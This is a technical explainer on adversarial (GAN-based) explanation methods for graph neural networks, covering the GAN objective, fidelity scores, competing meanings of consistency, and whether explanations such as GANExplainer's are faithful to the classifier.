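# Generative Adversarial Explainers for Deep Models: How They Work, the Consistency Problems They Address and Whether They Are Faithful

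## What are the parts of an adversarial explainer?

An adversarial explainer is a pair of neural networks, a generator and a discriminator, that learn to explain a third, the target model f. The target model is an already trained classifier whose weights stay fixed while the pair learns. The generator produces explanations of f's outputs. The discriminator learns to distinguish these explanations from examples that the designers have labelled real, and the generator learns to produce explanations that the discriminator classifies as real. This design comes from the generative adversarial network (GAN), a 2014 technique for generating realistic data such as images.

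This kind of discriminator compares explanations with other explanations or with real data. The main dispute about these systems is whether that comparison also reveals anything about f.

### The model being explained

A classifier takes an input and returns a score for each class, usually a probability. Training sets its many weights, none of which means much to a reader on its own. Adversarial explainers produce post hoc explanations, which are made after training. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes black boxes, which need such explanations, from models that people can read directly, such as decision trees.

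Many of them explain graph neural networks, classifiers whose input is a graph: a set of nodes joined by edges. A molecule is the usual example, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier designs follow one scheme, which they called message passing. Each node v starts with a list of numbers h_v describing it (for an atom, its element and so on). In every round the node adds up messages from its neighbours w, then updates its own numbers:

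m_v = Σ_w M(h_v, h_w, e_vw), and then new h_v = U(h_v, m_v)

Here e_vw describes the edge between the two nodes. After a fixed number of rounds, a readout function R combines the numbers of all nodes into one prediction, which must not depend on the order of the nodes. Training determines M, U and R. After three rounds, an atom's numbers depend on atoms up to three bonds away, so the network's score mixes the contributions of individual bonds, and a chemist needs a separate tool to find out which bonds mattered.

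Also, some tools that work on images are hard to apply to graphs. Yuan and colleagues point out that one can adjust an image's pixels gradually to raise a class score, but not a graph's edges, because each edge is either present or absent.

### What the generator produces

*GANExplainer* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), one of the first adversarial explainers for graphs, uses the Mutagenicity dataset, which contains 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*. Carbon rings carrying an NO2 (nitro) or NH2 (amino) group tend to be mutagenic, but carbon rings in general appear in both classes. Suppose a molecule has a carbon ring, one nitro group and a long tail of other atoms, and f has classified it as mutagenic.

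An explanation subgraph is the part of that molecule said to account for the answer, such as the nitro group and the bond that ties it to the ring. It may contain only atoms and bonds already in the molecule. A counterfactual is an altered molecule that gets a different answer. For example, replacing the nitro group with a hydrogen atom and keeping the same ring and tail gives a molecule that f classifies as harmless. The two often involve the same atoms, but a counterfactual must also specify what replaces them.

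A class-level explanation is a generated example of what f associates with a whole class, rather than an explanation of its prediction for a particular molecule. It might be a bare ring with two nitro groups that f scores as mutagenic with near certainty. In 2020, Yuan and colleagues found only one such method for graphs, XGNN, and warned that the patterns it generates may not exist in the real world. This is one reason to add a discriminator, which penalises impossible molecules when trained on real ones.

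### The generative adversarial network

In the original design, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced, the generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a sample, such as an image. The discriminator D takes a sample and returns the probability that it came from the training data. Both networks play for the same quantity, with opposite aims:

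min_G max_D V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real examples x, and the second is over random z. D raises V by scoring real examples near 1 and generated ones near 0, while G lowers V by producing samples that D scores highly. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

Each round of training draws a batch of real examples and a batch of generated ones and moves D's weights one step in the direction that raises V. It then draws fresh noise and moves G's weights one step in the direction that lowers V. Goodfellow and colleagues took one discriminator step per generator step because that required the least computation. They also found that early in training, the samples are so poor that D rejects them all with confidence, which leaves G almost no gradient to learn from. They therefore had G maximise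 log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same end point but gives a stronger gradient early on.

The end point is known exactly. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator returns

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x))

where p_data is the density of real examples and p_G that of generated ones. The game reaches its optimum only when the two densities coincide, and then D returns 1/2 everywhere, no better than a coin toss. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its best response at every step. Real networks have neither, and training can fail, for instance when the generator collapses to a handful of outputs.

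This theorem implies that a perfect generator reproduces the distribution of the examples its designers gave the discriminator as real. If those examples are explanations from another procedure, the generator produces similar explanations, with the same kinds of mistakes.

Later variants gave users control over what the generator produces. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, fed a label to both networks, so that a user could ask for a handwritten 7 instead of a random digit. Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016), in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, gave the label only to the generator and had the discriminator predict it. Their discriminator has one output for whether an image is real or generated and another for its class. L_source measures how well it does on the first, and L_class how well it does on the second. D maximises L_source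 + L_class, while G maximises L_class − L_source, so the generator is trained to produce images that look real to the discriminator and whose class is easy to recognise.

Odena and colleagues ran their generated images through Inception, an image classifier trained separately from the discriminator. It recognised the intended class in about 10% of cases, against 81% for real images at the same resolution. The image quality of 2016 accounts for part of the gap. Still, success with the discriminator's own class output clearly did not guarantee success with another classifier, which matters for an explainer because there the other classifier is f, the model being explained.

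*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) replaced the discriminator's probability with an unbounded score. The difference between the average scores of real and generated samples estimates how far one distribution would have to move to become the other. This gives the generator a usable gradient even when the two distributions do not overlap.

### What changes in an explainer

An explanation has to be about something, so random noise no longer suffices as the generator's input. In GANExplainer the generator receives the graph to be explained. Its successor, which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *ACGAN-GNNExplainer*, built on the auxiliary-classifier design, adds the label that f assigned to that graph. The generator compresses the graph into a short code and expands the code into a mask, one number per edge. Multiplying the mask by the table of existing edges sets every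 non-existent edge to zero, and so the result can only be a part of the input. Keeping the edges with the highest numbers gives the explanation subgraph. (A class-level generator has no single input to receive and can keep the noise, the label or both.)

The discriminator's "real" examples also change. For a subgraph explainer, they are reference explanations that another procedure computes beforehand, because no set of true explanations is available.

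Li and colleagues first trained ACGAN-GNNExplainer on the ordinary adversarial losses and found the fidelity of the explanations unsatisfactory. Their diagnosis was that nothing in the generator's loss referred to f. They therefore added a term. With x for the input graph and s for the explanation, the generator now minimises

−E[log D(s)] − E[log P(class | s)] + λ · (average squared difference between f(x) and f(s))

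The first term rewards resemblance to the reference explanations. The second rewards explanations whose class the discriminator can recognise. Only the third runs the explanation through f, and λ sets its weight, which is 2.0 on the synthetic graphs, 4.0 on Mutagenicity and 4.5 on NCI1, a collection of compounds screened against lung cancer cells. GANExplainer has a similar squared-error term. Li and colleagues describe f as a black box, but the generator needs gradients through f to learn from the third term by ordinary backpropagation, and that requires access to f's internals as well as its outputs.

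The adversarial part of the explainer is separate from the part that ties the explanation to the model f. The discriminator encourages a kind of consistency, a word used for several different requirements in this literature. The f-term tests agreement with the model in one particular way, by checking whether f gives the same output from the explanation alone.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what f relies on, and plausible if it looks realistic or convincing to a person or a discriminator. We usually want both, but an explanation can have one property without the other.

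If most of the mutagenic molecules in a training set came from a laboratory that happened to study chlorine compounds, a network f trained on it might learn to rely on chlorine and ignore nitro groups. Suppose an explainer then highlights the nitro group of some molecule. A chemist would find this convincing because nitro groups do cause mutations, and a discriminator whose real examples mostly show nitro groups would accept it too. Yet f would give the same answer without the nitro group. Highlighting the chlorine atom would look wrong to both the chemist and the discriminator, even though it would correctly show what f relies on. It would also be far more useful, because it would expose a fault in the model.

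Benchmarks have the same problem. In many synthetic graph datasets, the label is determined by a pattern the builders planted, such as a small house-shaped group of nodes, and an explainer scores higher if it finds that pattern. Yuan and colleagues caution that the planted pattern only approximates the true answer, because nobody knows whether the trained network uses it. Current practice separates plausibility from fidelity. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) describes plausibility as the recovery of annotated structures, and fidelity as a property measured by altering the input and reading the change in f's output. This distinction weakens one argument in ACGAN-GNNExplainer. Li and colleagues present the visual closeness of their explanations to the reference explanations as evidence of faithfulness, but it is evidence only to the extent that the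 references are themselves faithful.

### Three scores

Evidence on graph explanations repeatedly uses three scores: the model's score for the whole graph, for the graph without the explanation subgraph, and for the subgraph alone. In one example, f classifies a molecule as mutagenic with a score of 0.90. The score is 0.30 without the explanation subgraph and 0.85 for the subgraph alone. With two classes, the prediction changes at 0.5.

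Fidelity-plus is the drop in the score when the explanation is removed, here 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. A high value suggests that f's score depended on this part, so people read it as a measure of necessity. Fidelity-minus is the drop when only the explanation is kept, here 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. It measures sufficiency, and a low value is better because it means the part is nearly enough by itself. It would be negative if the explanation alone scored 0.95. Papers report averages of both over many test cases.

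Explanation accuracy is the share of test cases in which the explanation alone yields the right prediction. This molecule counts as a success because 0.85 and 0.90 are both above 0.5.

Necessity and sufficiency need not go together. If the molecule had two nitro groups and the explanation showed one, that group might well be sufficient, but removing it would barely change the score because the other would remain. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) calls an explanation faithful only if it is both sufficient and necessary, and combines the two scores in a harmonic mean, which is zero if either score is zero. It proves that on some tasks, a minimal subgraph that is just enough to identify the class has a faithfulness score of zero.

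Both Fidelity scores also have a version that counts changed answers instead of subtracting probabilities. In the worked case, the counting version gives 1 for Fidelity-plus because the answer changed, and 0 for Fidelity-minus because it did not. If the remainder had scored 0.55 instead of 0.30, the probability version of Fidelity-plus would still be 0.35, but the counting version would be 0 because the answer would have stayed the same.

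The definition of "right" also varies. Li and colleagues define it as agreement with f's answer on the whole graph, while *GInX-Eval* (2023) measures its Fidelity scores against the label in the dataset. When f is wrong, an explanation that reproduces its mistake succeeds under the first definition but fails under the second.

A paper's reported scores don't always follow its printed definition, either. In the ACGAN-GNNExplainer results on BA-Shapes, a synthetic graph with planted house-shaped motifs, explanation accuracy and Fidelity-minus add up to 0.94 for every method at every explanation size, and all the values are multiples of 1/34. The paper defines Fidelity using differences between probabilities, which would rarely all be multiples of 1/34, as proportions of 34 test cases would be. If both scores measured agreement with f's original answer, they would add up to 1. Most likely, both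 are based on correct dataset labels, and 0.94 is f's own accuracy on the whole graphs.

The names can also be swapped. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) appears to use "plus" for keeping the explanation and "minus" for removing it. The scores mean little without the size of the explanation, because an "explanation" consisting of the entire input already gets the maximum Fidelity-plus, as *Zorro* (2021) notes.

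## What does consistency mean, and which kinds can a discriminator enforce?

Adversarial explainers for graphs began with a criticism of Gem, a 2021 graph explainer that trains a generator to produce explanation subgraphs without a discriminator. In the GANExplainer paper, Li and colleagues called Gem's explanations inconsistent and blamed the lack of a discriminator to monitor the generator. They don't define consistency, but they also write that Gem does not consistently get accurate explanations, so they probably mean that an explainer should be about equally accurate across inputs, datasets and explanation sizes.

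By that standard, the benefit of the discriminator is unclear. On BA-Shapes, GANExplainer's explanations are more accurate than Gem's at four of the five explanation sizes, but their accuracy ranges from 0.76 to 1.00, whereas Gem's is 0.94 at all five. GANExplainer's loss does not penalise unevenness, because it is an average over training examples, so good results on some can offset bad results on others.

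Other papers use "consistency" for quite different requirements, and a discriminator can enforce only some of them.

### Three conditions on an altered input

The clearest definitions come from work on images. Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, built a generator that alters an image step by step so that f's score for a class rises or falls. Let I(x, δ) be the image it produces when a user asks for a version of image x with f's score moved by δ. They require:

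- Data consistency: I(x, δ) looks realistic next to other samples. Formally, it lies on the data manifold, roughly the set of images that could occur in the real data.
- Model agreement, which they call compatibility with f: f(I(x, δ)) ≈ f(x) + δ.
- Self-consistency: I(x, 0) = x and I(I(x, δ), −δ) = x. Asking for no change returns the input, and reversing a change restores it.

A generator can meet any two of these and fail the third. Suppose f gives a chest X-ray a score of 0.3 for some disease and the user asks for 0.8. A generator that always returned the original X-ray would be realistic and self-consistent, but the score would stay at 0.3. Another might return a realistic X-ray of a different patient that f scores at 0.8, but if it also returns a different patient's X-ray when asked for no change, it isn't self-consistent. A third could add pixel noise chosen to raise the score to 0.8.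 Subtracting the noise would restore the original, but the noisy image wouldn't resemble a real X-ray.

Singla and colleagues give each condition its own loss terms and rely on the adversarial loss for data consistency. The mathematics of the discriminator shows why they also need the other loss terms.

### What the adversarial loss measures

Take a fixed generator and ask for the best discriminator against it. If p_data(s) is the density of an explanation s among the reference explanations and p_G(s) its density among generated ones, the quantity that the discriminator maximises is

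V = ∫ [p_data(s) log D(s) + p_G(s) log(1 − D(s))] ds

A discriminator of unlimited capacity can choose its output separately for every s, so it is enough to maximise the bracket at each point. With a = p_data(s), b = p_G(s) and y = D(s), the bracket is a log y + b log(1 − y). Its derivative, a/y − b/(1 − y), is zero at y = a/(a + b), and the second derivative is negative, so this is the maximum. This gives the formula for the best discriminator quoted earlier:

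D(s) = p_data(s) / (p_data(s) + p_G(s))

If a nitro group makes up 30% of the reference explanations but only 10% of the generated ones, the best discriminator outputs 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 for it. The output depends only on how common the explanation is in each collection.

Putting this D back into V leaves the loss that the generator still has to reduce:

C(G) = E_data[log(p_data / (p_data + p_G))] + E_G[log(p_G / (p_data + p_G))]

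Let m = (p_data + p_G)/2 be the average of the two densities. Each denominator is then 2m, and taking out the two factors of 1/2 gives

C(G) = −log 4 + KL(p_data ‖ m) + KL(p_G ‖ m) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_data, p_G)

KL(p ‖ m), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/m) over examples drawn from p. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average of the two KL terms. The JSD is zero only when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum of log 2 when they do not overlap, so C(G) ranges from −log 4 to 0. Goodfellow and colleagues proved this for the original GAN.

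The target model f does not appear in C(G). If we replaced f with a different classifier but kept the same reference explanations, the same generator would minimize the adversarial loss.

Changing the adversarial loss does not make it depend on f. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) reviews GANs that replace the Jensen–Shannon divergence with other measures of the difference between distributions, but these still compare only p_data with p_G. Training minimises the divergence only if the discriminator is optimal, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) stresses, and real training behaves differently. *The relativistic discriminator* (2018) points out that the standard generator step only raises D on generated examples towards 1, whereas directly reducing the divergence would also lower D on real examples until both met at 1/2. These departures affect how well the generator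 matches the references, but they add no information about f.

### A generator that swaps the answers

A small example shows how badly this can fail. Two graphs, x₁ and x₂, have the same predicted class, and each contains motifs A and B. In x₁, f relies on A because an atom next to B cancels B's contribution. In x₂, such an atom is next to A, so f relies on B. Message passing allows this because a motif's effect on the score depends on its neighbours. Suppose the reference explanations are perfect, giving A for x₁ and B for x₂.

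A generator that returns B for x₁ and A for x₂ is wrong every time. But half of its explanations are A and half are B, as in the references, so p_G = p_data. The best discriminator then returns 1/2 for every explanation, and the adversarial loss is at its minimum of −log 4. A generator that ignored its input and chose A or B at random with equal probability would reach the same loss. Having the discriminator also predict the class would not help, because both graphs belong to the same class.

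The squared-error term that Li and colleagues add to tie the generator to f may not penalize the swap. Suppose f scores both whole graphs at 0.9, and also scores each motif at 0.9 on its own, without the atom that cancels it. The squared difference is then zero for the swapped explanations as well. Explanation accuracy would be 100%, and Fidelity-minus would be a perfect 0.

Removing the explanation from the graph would reveal the mistake. If f's score for x₁ falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when A is removed but stays at 0.9 when B is removed, Fidelity-plus is 0.8 for the right explanation and 0 for the swapped one. Neither the discriminator nor the added term includes this test during training.

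### Showing the discriminator the input as well

In GANExplainer's loss, the discriminator receives one graph at a time, but it could instead receive the input and the explanation together. *Adversarially Learned Inference* (2016) worked out the theory for a GAN whose discriminator judges an image together with its hidden code. The derivation for single examples carries over to pairs, and the generator is now optimal when it matches the joint distribution of the pairs.

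For an explainer, the pairs are (x, s). In the swapped example, the reference pairs are (x₁, A) and (x₂, B), and the generated pairs are (x₁, B) and (x₂, A). They have no overlap, so a perfect discriminator separates them with certainty and the generator's loss is 0, its worst possible value. More generally, the references and the generator explain the same inputs, so they can have the same distribution of pairs only if they give the same explanations for each input. (Even a discriminator that officially sees only s might recover the pairing if s carries traces of its input, such as a list of all the atoms in the molecule.)

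This solves the swapping problem, but the generator then only learns to copy the reference procedure input by input, including any errors in the references. If there is one reference per graph, an ordinary loss that compares the two masks edge by edge has the same optimum.

### References computed from f

The other way to bring f in is through the "real" examples. GANExplainer takes its ground truth from Gem's distillation step, which estimates the causal effect of individual edges on f's prediction, so these references depend on f. But in the swapped example, the references were perfect and the generator still got every answer wrong. An adversarial loss transfers the references' information about f to individual explanations only if the discriminator can also tell which input each explanation belongs to.

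Singla and colleagues use f more directly in the discriminator's examples. They divide f's score range into equal bins and give the discriminator each real image with the bin that contains f's score for it. In theory this would be enough for model agreement, because real images are always paired with the correct bin, and a perfect discriminator would reject a generated image labelled 0.8–0.9 that f scores at 0.4. In practice, the discriminator has to learn the relation between images and bins from a limited number of examples, so it learns only an approximation of f. They therefore also run the generated image through f and penalise the gap between f's score and the requested one.

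Even perfect model agreement would not show what f relies on. One motivating case is a doctor who needs to know whether a classifier for Alzheimer's disease responds to the disease or to the patient's age. If the two are correlated in the data, images with high scores mostly show older brains, and training the generator to match the distribution of those images encourages it to add signs of age whether or not f uses them.

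Even with these bins, self-consistency needs separate loss terms that compare the output with the original input. When the user asks for no change, the generator could return another person's scan from the same bin, and the discriminator would accept it as a real image with the right label.

### Explaining an explanation again

Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) use "self-consistency" in another sense in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*. They study self-interpretable graph networks, which select an explanation subgraph and base their predictions on it. They feed this subgraph back into the same network and check whether it selects the same edges again, which it often does not. They measure inconsistency by the difference between the edges' importance scores in the two passes, such as the average of |m₁ − m₂|, where m₁ and m₂ are an edge's scores in the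 first and second pass.

The direct cause is message passing. The first explanation reduces the weight of some edges, which changes the messages reaching nearby nodes, and the network computes an edge's importance from those nodes. But the scores of many edges hardly change, especially those in the annotated explanation. Tai and colleagues hypothesise that training gives some edges a stable signal, high or low, while the remaining scores depend mostly on the edges' surroundings. In support, they vary the penalty on large explanations during training on BA-2Motifs, a synthetic dataset with planted motifs. Under a weak penalty, the important edges are largely stable. Under the strongest, their scores depend on their surroundings even more than those of unimportant edges do, and classification accuracy falls from about 95–97% to 81%. This fits the hypothesis, but it is a correlation from one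 type of network on one dataset.

Their remedy lowers the score of unstable edges without any retraining:

new score = max(0, (1 − η · |m₁ − m₂|) · m₁)

With η = 1, an edge that drops from 0.8 to 0.3 between passes gets a new score of 0.4, so a stable edge that stays at 0.7 now ranks above it. The correction requires one extra pass, which adds about 4–6% more computation in practice, and Tai and colleagues report better explanations across several designs and datasets. The method doesn't use a discriminator. Consistency between passes is also weak evidence of faithfulness on its own, since a network that always highlighted the same irrelevant bond would be perfectly consistent.

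### Why explanations change between runs

Stability means that similar inputs, or repeated training runs, yield similar explanations. Attention-based graph networks learn how much weight to give each neighbouring node, but explanations read off from these weights often differ substantially between similar inputs. *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how adding edges or nodes during training or testing makes these explanations unstable.

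Repeated runs of an explainer can produce different explanations for the same input. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *On Consistency in Graph Neural Network Interpretation*, give an example from sentiment classification, where the nodes of a graph are words and the edges are grammatical links. The sentence, labelled positive, predicts that a film won't win any Academy Awards but will win some hearts. They explained the classifier's answer twice with GNNExplainer, a widely used tool that learns a separate mask for each graph. One run highlighted "definitely win some hearts", while the other highlighted "win academy awards" but left out "isn't".

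Both fragments are positive, and that is enough for GNNExplainer. Like many other explainers, it searches for a small subgraph s that preserves f's answer:

minimise H(f(x), f(s)), with the size of s below a limit

H is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when f gives the subgraph s the same scores as the whole graph x. Many subgraphs can achieve this. A molecule with 30 bonds has 593,775 subsets of six bonds, and the random starting point of the search helps determine which of the subgraphs with low cross-entropy it finds.

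Zhao and colleagues identify two ways a wrong subgraph s can preserve f's prediction for x. The subgraph may be an off-distribution input, such as an impossible molecule, that f happens to put in the right class. Or f may process s differently from x and still predict the same class.

A discriminator trained on realistic subgraphs could help the generator avoid impossible molecules. It does not address a different route to the same class, and the swapped example suggests that it may not remove the instability either. The correct and swapped generators in that example have equally low losses, so two training runs could produce opposite explanations.

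### Aligning internal representations

The remedy of Zhao and colleagues involves no adversary. They compare what happens inside f when it processes the whole graph and when it processes the explanation. If h_v^l(x) is the list of numbers that describes node v after layer l, they add the term

L_align = Σ_l Σ_v ‖h_v^l(x) − h_v^l(s)‖²

to the original objective, with a weight λ. The assumption is that if a layer gives two graphs similar representations, the later layers will process them similarly. The term needs access to f's internals as well as its outputs.

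Plain distance weights every number in h equally, so they also developed a version based on anchors. It collects representations from other graphs in the dataset, groups them into about 20 clusters and describes each node by its distances to the cluster centres. The explanation must then produce distances similar to those of the original graph. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2023), the later version of the work, adds two variants. One replaces the distances with probabilities of belonging to each cluster, and the other trains a separate network to estimate how much the two representations have in common.

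They tested these terms on GNNExplainer and on PGExplainer, which trains one network to explain all graphs. The table gives results for the version with cluster probabilities, which did best in most cases. AUROC is the percentage chance that a random edge from the annotated explanation gets a higher weight than a random edge outside it. Disagreement is the average structural Hamming distance, a count of edge differences, between the sets of six highest-ranked edges from five runs. Tree-Grid is a synthetic dataset with planted grids, and Mutag is their name for Mutagenicity.

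| Explainer and dataset | AUROC without alignment | AUROC with alignment | Disagreement without alignment | Disagreement with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer, Tree-Grid | 86.2 | 92.5 | 4.39 | 2.13 |
| PGExplainer, Tree-Grid | 92.7 | 96.4 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| GNNExplainer, Mutag | 74.9 | 79.3 | 4.78 | 3.85 |
| PGExplainer, Mutag | 83.7 | 95.9 | 3.42 | 1.15 |

PGExplainer becomes almost perfectly stable on Tree-Grid, while GNNExplainer still varies a lot on Mutag. The AUROC figures measure how well each method recovers the annotated explanation, so they are more direct evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

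To test faithfulness, Zhao and colleagues trained a model with a known fault. Their MixMotif dataset attaches one of three motifs (a cycle, a house or a grid) to one of three base graphs (a tree, a ladder or a wheel), and the motif determines the label. In the clean version, all combinations are equally likely. In the biased version, each motif has its own base, on which it appears 80% of the time, so a classifier can use the base as a shortcut. The classifier trained on biased data scored 99.4% on biased test graphs but only 76.5% on clean ones.

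A faithful explainer should therefore highlight the motif less for the biased classifier than for the clean one. Plain PGExplainer highlighted it about equally for both, with an AUROC on the motif of 0.711 for the clean classifier and 0.748 for the biased one. With alignment, the AUROC was 0.795 for the clean classifier and 0.266 for the biased one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that alignment exposes the bias and PGExplainer alone misses it.

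The score of 0.266 may be an overcorrection. The explainer usually ranked motif edges below the others, as if the base mattered more. But a classifier that used only the base could get at most about 80% on the biased test and 33% on the clean one. The actual classifier did far better on both, so it must still have relied heavily on the motif. The experiment shows that alignment makes the explanation respond to a change in f, but it doesn't show that the new explanation weights the motif and the base correctly.

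### Which loss enforces which kind

| Kind of consistency | Loss term that enforces it | Can a discriminator enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data consistency | Adversarial loss | Yes, relative to the examples labelled real |
| Model agreement | Gap between f's score for the generated example and the requested score (Singla and colleagues), or between f's outputs for the explanation and the whole graph (Li and colleagues) | In theory, if each real example comes with f's output for it |
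| Self-consistency | Difference between the input and its reconstruction, after a request for no change or after reversing a change (Singla and colleagues) | No |
| Same result when explaining an explanation | None; Tai and colleagues correct the scores after training | No |
| Even accuracy across inputs and settings | None; the f-term in GANExplainer improves only the average | No |
| Stability across similar inputs | None in GANExplainer; Hu and colleagues define stability requirements for attention-based explanations | No |
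| Stability across training runs | Alignment of f's internal representations (Zhao and colleagues) | Not when several generators match the references equally well |

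## How does a generator find the part of a graph behind a prediction?

Gem, GANExplainer and ACGAN-GNNExplainer all give every edge of the input graph a weight and present the edges with the highest weights as the explanation. Their generators learn which edges to weight highly from examples, which all three methods create by deleting edges from a graph and observing how f's output changes.

### Deleting one edge at a time

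Lin, Lan and Li (2021), in *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, based Gem on Granger causality, a test that Clive Granger devised for time series. One series Granger-causes another if knowing it improves the prediction of the other. Gem applies the idea to edges. An edge e matters if f's error grows once the edge is gone. With y for the true label and L for f's own training loss, the contribution of e is

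Δ(e) = L(y, f(G without e)) − L(y, f(G))

Suppose f gives a mutagenic molecule a score of 0.90 for the right class, so its loss is −log 0.90 = 0.11. Removing the bond that ties the nitro group to the ring lowers the score to 0.30 and raises the loss to 1.20, so this bond contributes about 1.10. Removing a bond in the tail lowers the score only to 0.88, so that bond contributes 0.02. Gem computes this contribution for every bond, sorts the bonds and keeps the top K as the reference explanation. A molecule with 30 bonds takes 31 runs of f.

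For molecules, Lin and colleagues also require the selected bonds to be connected, because the chemical groups they are looking for are connected. They omit this rule where an explanation may consist of scattered parts, such as cells in a tissue sample.

Using the true label in the formula is a problem when f is wrong. Suppose f scores a harmless molecule at 0.90 for mutagenic because of its nitro group. The true class scores 0.10, so the loss is 2.30. Deleting the nitro group's bond raises the true class's score to 0.70 and cuts the loss to 0.36. The bond behind the mistake therefore gets a contribution of −1.95 and ranks last, so the reference explanation omits it, even though it is what someone investigating the mistake most needs to see. ACGAN-GNNExplainer instead compares f's predicted probabilities before and after the deletion, which avoids this problem as long as the probabilities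 are for the predicted class.

### Edges that matter only together

Single deletions also fail when either of two parts of a graph is enough for the prediction. Suppose a molecule has two such nitro groups. The score from f is 0.90 for the whole molecule, 0.89 without one group and 0.20 without both. Deleting both groups raises the loss by 1.50, but deleting only one raises it by 0.01. Deleting a bond in the tail lowers the score to 0.86 and raises the loss by 0.05, so the bond ranks above both nitro groups.

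The opposite case, in which f needs both groups, is less of a problem. Deleting either group removes the whole effect, so both get a high contribution and rank near the top.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the contributions of different edges aren't independent. In a graph with cycles, for instance, a node's direct neighbour may also reach it in two steps, so deleting one edge leaves another route open. They respond with graph rules such as connectivity, which make the selected subgraph more sensible but leave the two nitro groups at 0.01 each. Gem and its two adversarial successors test only single edges. Testing pairs of bonds would reveal the redundancy, but it would require 435 more runs of f for a 30-bond molecule, and testing triples would require another 4,060.

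### How Gem's generator learns the ranking

Gem trains a generator to predict these contributions, so that it can explain a new graph in one pass. An encoder with three message-passing layers gives each node i a code z_i of 16 numbers, and a decoder turns the codes of two nodes into a weight for the edge between them:

weight(i, j) = σ(z_i · z_j)

σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the root mean square error between these weights and the contributions computed for the same graph. When f classifies single nodes, Gem also marks the node to explain by labelling it 0, its neighbours 1, the nodes two steps away 2 and so on.

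The main gain is speed. On BA-Shapes, Gem took 0.5 milliseconds per explanation, compared with 6.7 for PGExplainer and 265 for GNNExplainer, which starts a new search for every input. Lin and colleagues note that the generator is unnecessary when a graph's true label is available, because the deletion procedure can then explain that graph directly.

Their examples from Mutagenicity show that an explanation can make chemical sense but fail to reproduce f's prediction. In two molecules, PGExplainer identified the nitro group, but f gave the resulting subgraphs a low probability of being mutagenic. Gem's explanations of the same molecules included both the nitro group and the carbon ring, and f's prediction apparently depended on the ring too.

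### GANExplainer

GANExplainer keeps the generator that outputs edge weights and adds a discriminator. Its generator is deeper than Gem's. The encoder has six layers for the synthetic graphs and seven for the molecules, and the decoder has two. The method multiplies the matrix of weights, W, by the adjacency matrix, A, which records the existing edges, so that no new edges can appear.

For three atoms in a chain, 1–2–3, W might contain 0.9 for the pair 1–2, 0.3 for 2–3 and 0.8 for 1–3. Atoms 1 and 3 are not bonded, so A has a 0 for that pair and the 0.8 disappears.

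The loss is computed by running f on this weighted graph, whereas the tests keep only the K heaviest edges, at full weight. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee a good test result. For example, if every bond has a weight between 0.95 and 1, f may give almost the same output as it does for the whole molecule, which would bring the squared-error term close to zero. But the final explanation depends on the order of the weights, which could be arbitrary.

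The discriminator is a three-layer graph classifier. Although Li and colleagues compute reference explanations with Gem's procedure, they describe a discriminator that learns to label whole input graphs as real and the generator's output as fake. With x for the input graph and s for the weighted subgraph, the generator minimises

E[log(1 − D(s))] + λ · (1/N) · Σ (f(x) − f(s))²

where N is the number of nodes and λ is 2 for the synthetic graphs and 3 for the molecules.

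As described, this loss has a useless solution in which every edge gets a weight of 1. The generated graph is then identical to the input, so no discriminator can tell the two apart. The output of f also stays the same, so the second term is zero. Nothing in the loss favours a small explanation or ranks one edge above another.

An arbitrary ranking would be unlikely to produce GANExplainer's scores on Tree-Cycles, so either training stopped before reaching this solution or the description is incomplete. The paper also lists the reference explanation among the generator's inputs, so explaining a new graph would require running Gem's procedure first. *Reliable and Faithful Generative Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of this work, calls the method GAN-GNNExplainer. In this version, the reference explanations are the real examples, and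 the generator receives only the graph.

The doctoral thesis behind these papers, Li (2024), *Faithful and Fair Generative Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, sets out the training loop for the revised method. After computing the references and starting both networks from random weights, it repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of training graphs with their reference explanations.
2. Run the generator on the graphs to get one explanation for each.
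3. Change the discriminator's weights to raise log D(reference) + log(1 − D(explanation)).
4. Change the generator's weights to lower log(1 − D(explanation)) plus the squared difference between f's two outputs.

### ACGAN-GNNExplainer

ACGAN-GNNExplainer follows nearly the same loop, but with f's predicted label as an extra input to the generator and a five-layer discriminator that also predicts a class. With r for a reference explanation, the discriminator minimises

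−E[log D(r)] − E[log(1 − D(s))] − E[log P(class | r)] − E[log P(class | s)]

The first two terms of the discriminator's loss train it to separate references from generated explanations, and the last two train it to classify both. The published formula has no logarithm in the third term, which is presumably a misprint. The generator's loss, given earlier, uses −log D(s) where GANExplainer uses log(1 − D(s)).

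The generator and the discriminator both have lower loss when the discriminator classifies generated explanations correctly. The generator can therefore learn to produce patterns that make the class easy for the discriminator to identify, whether or not those patterns affect f's output.

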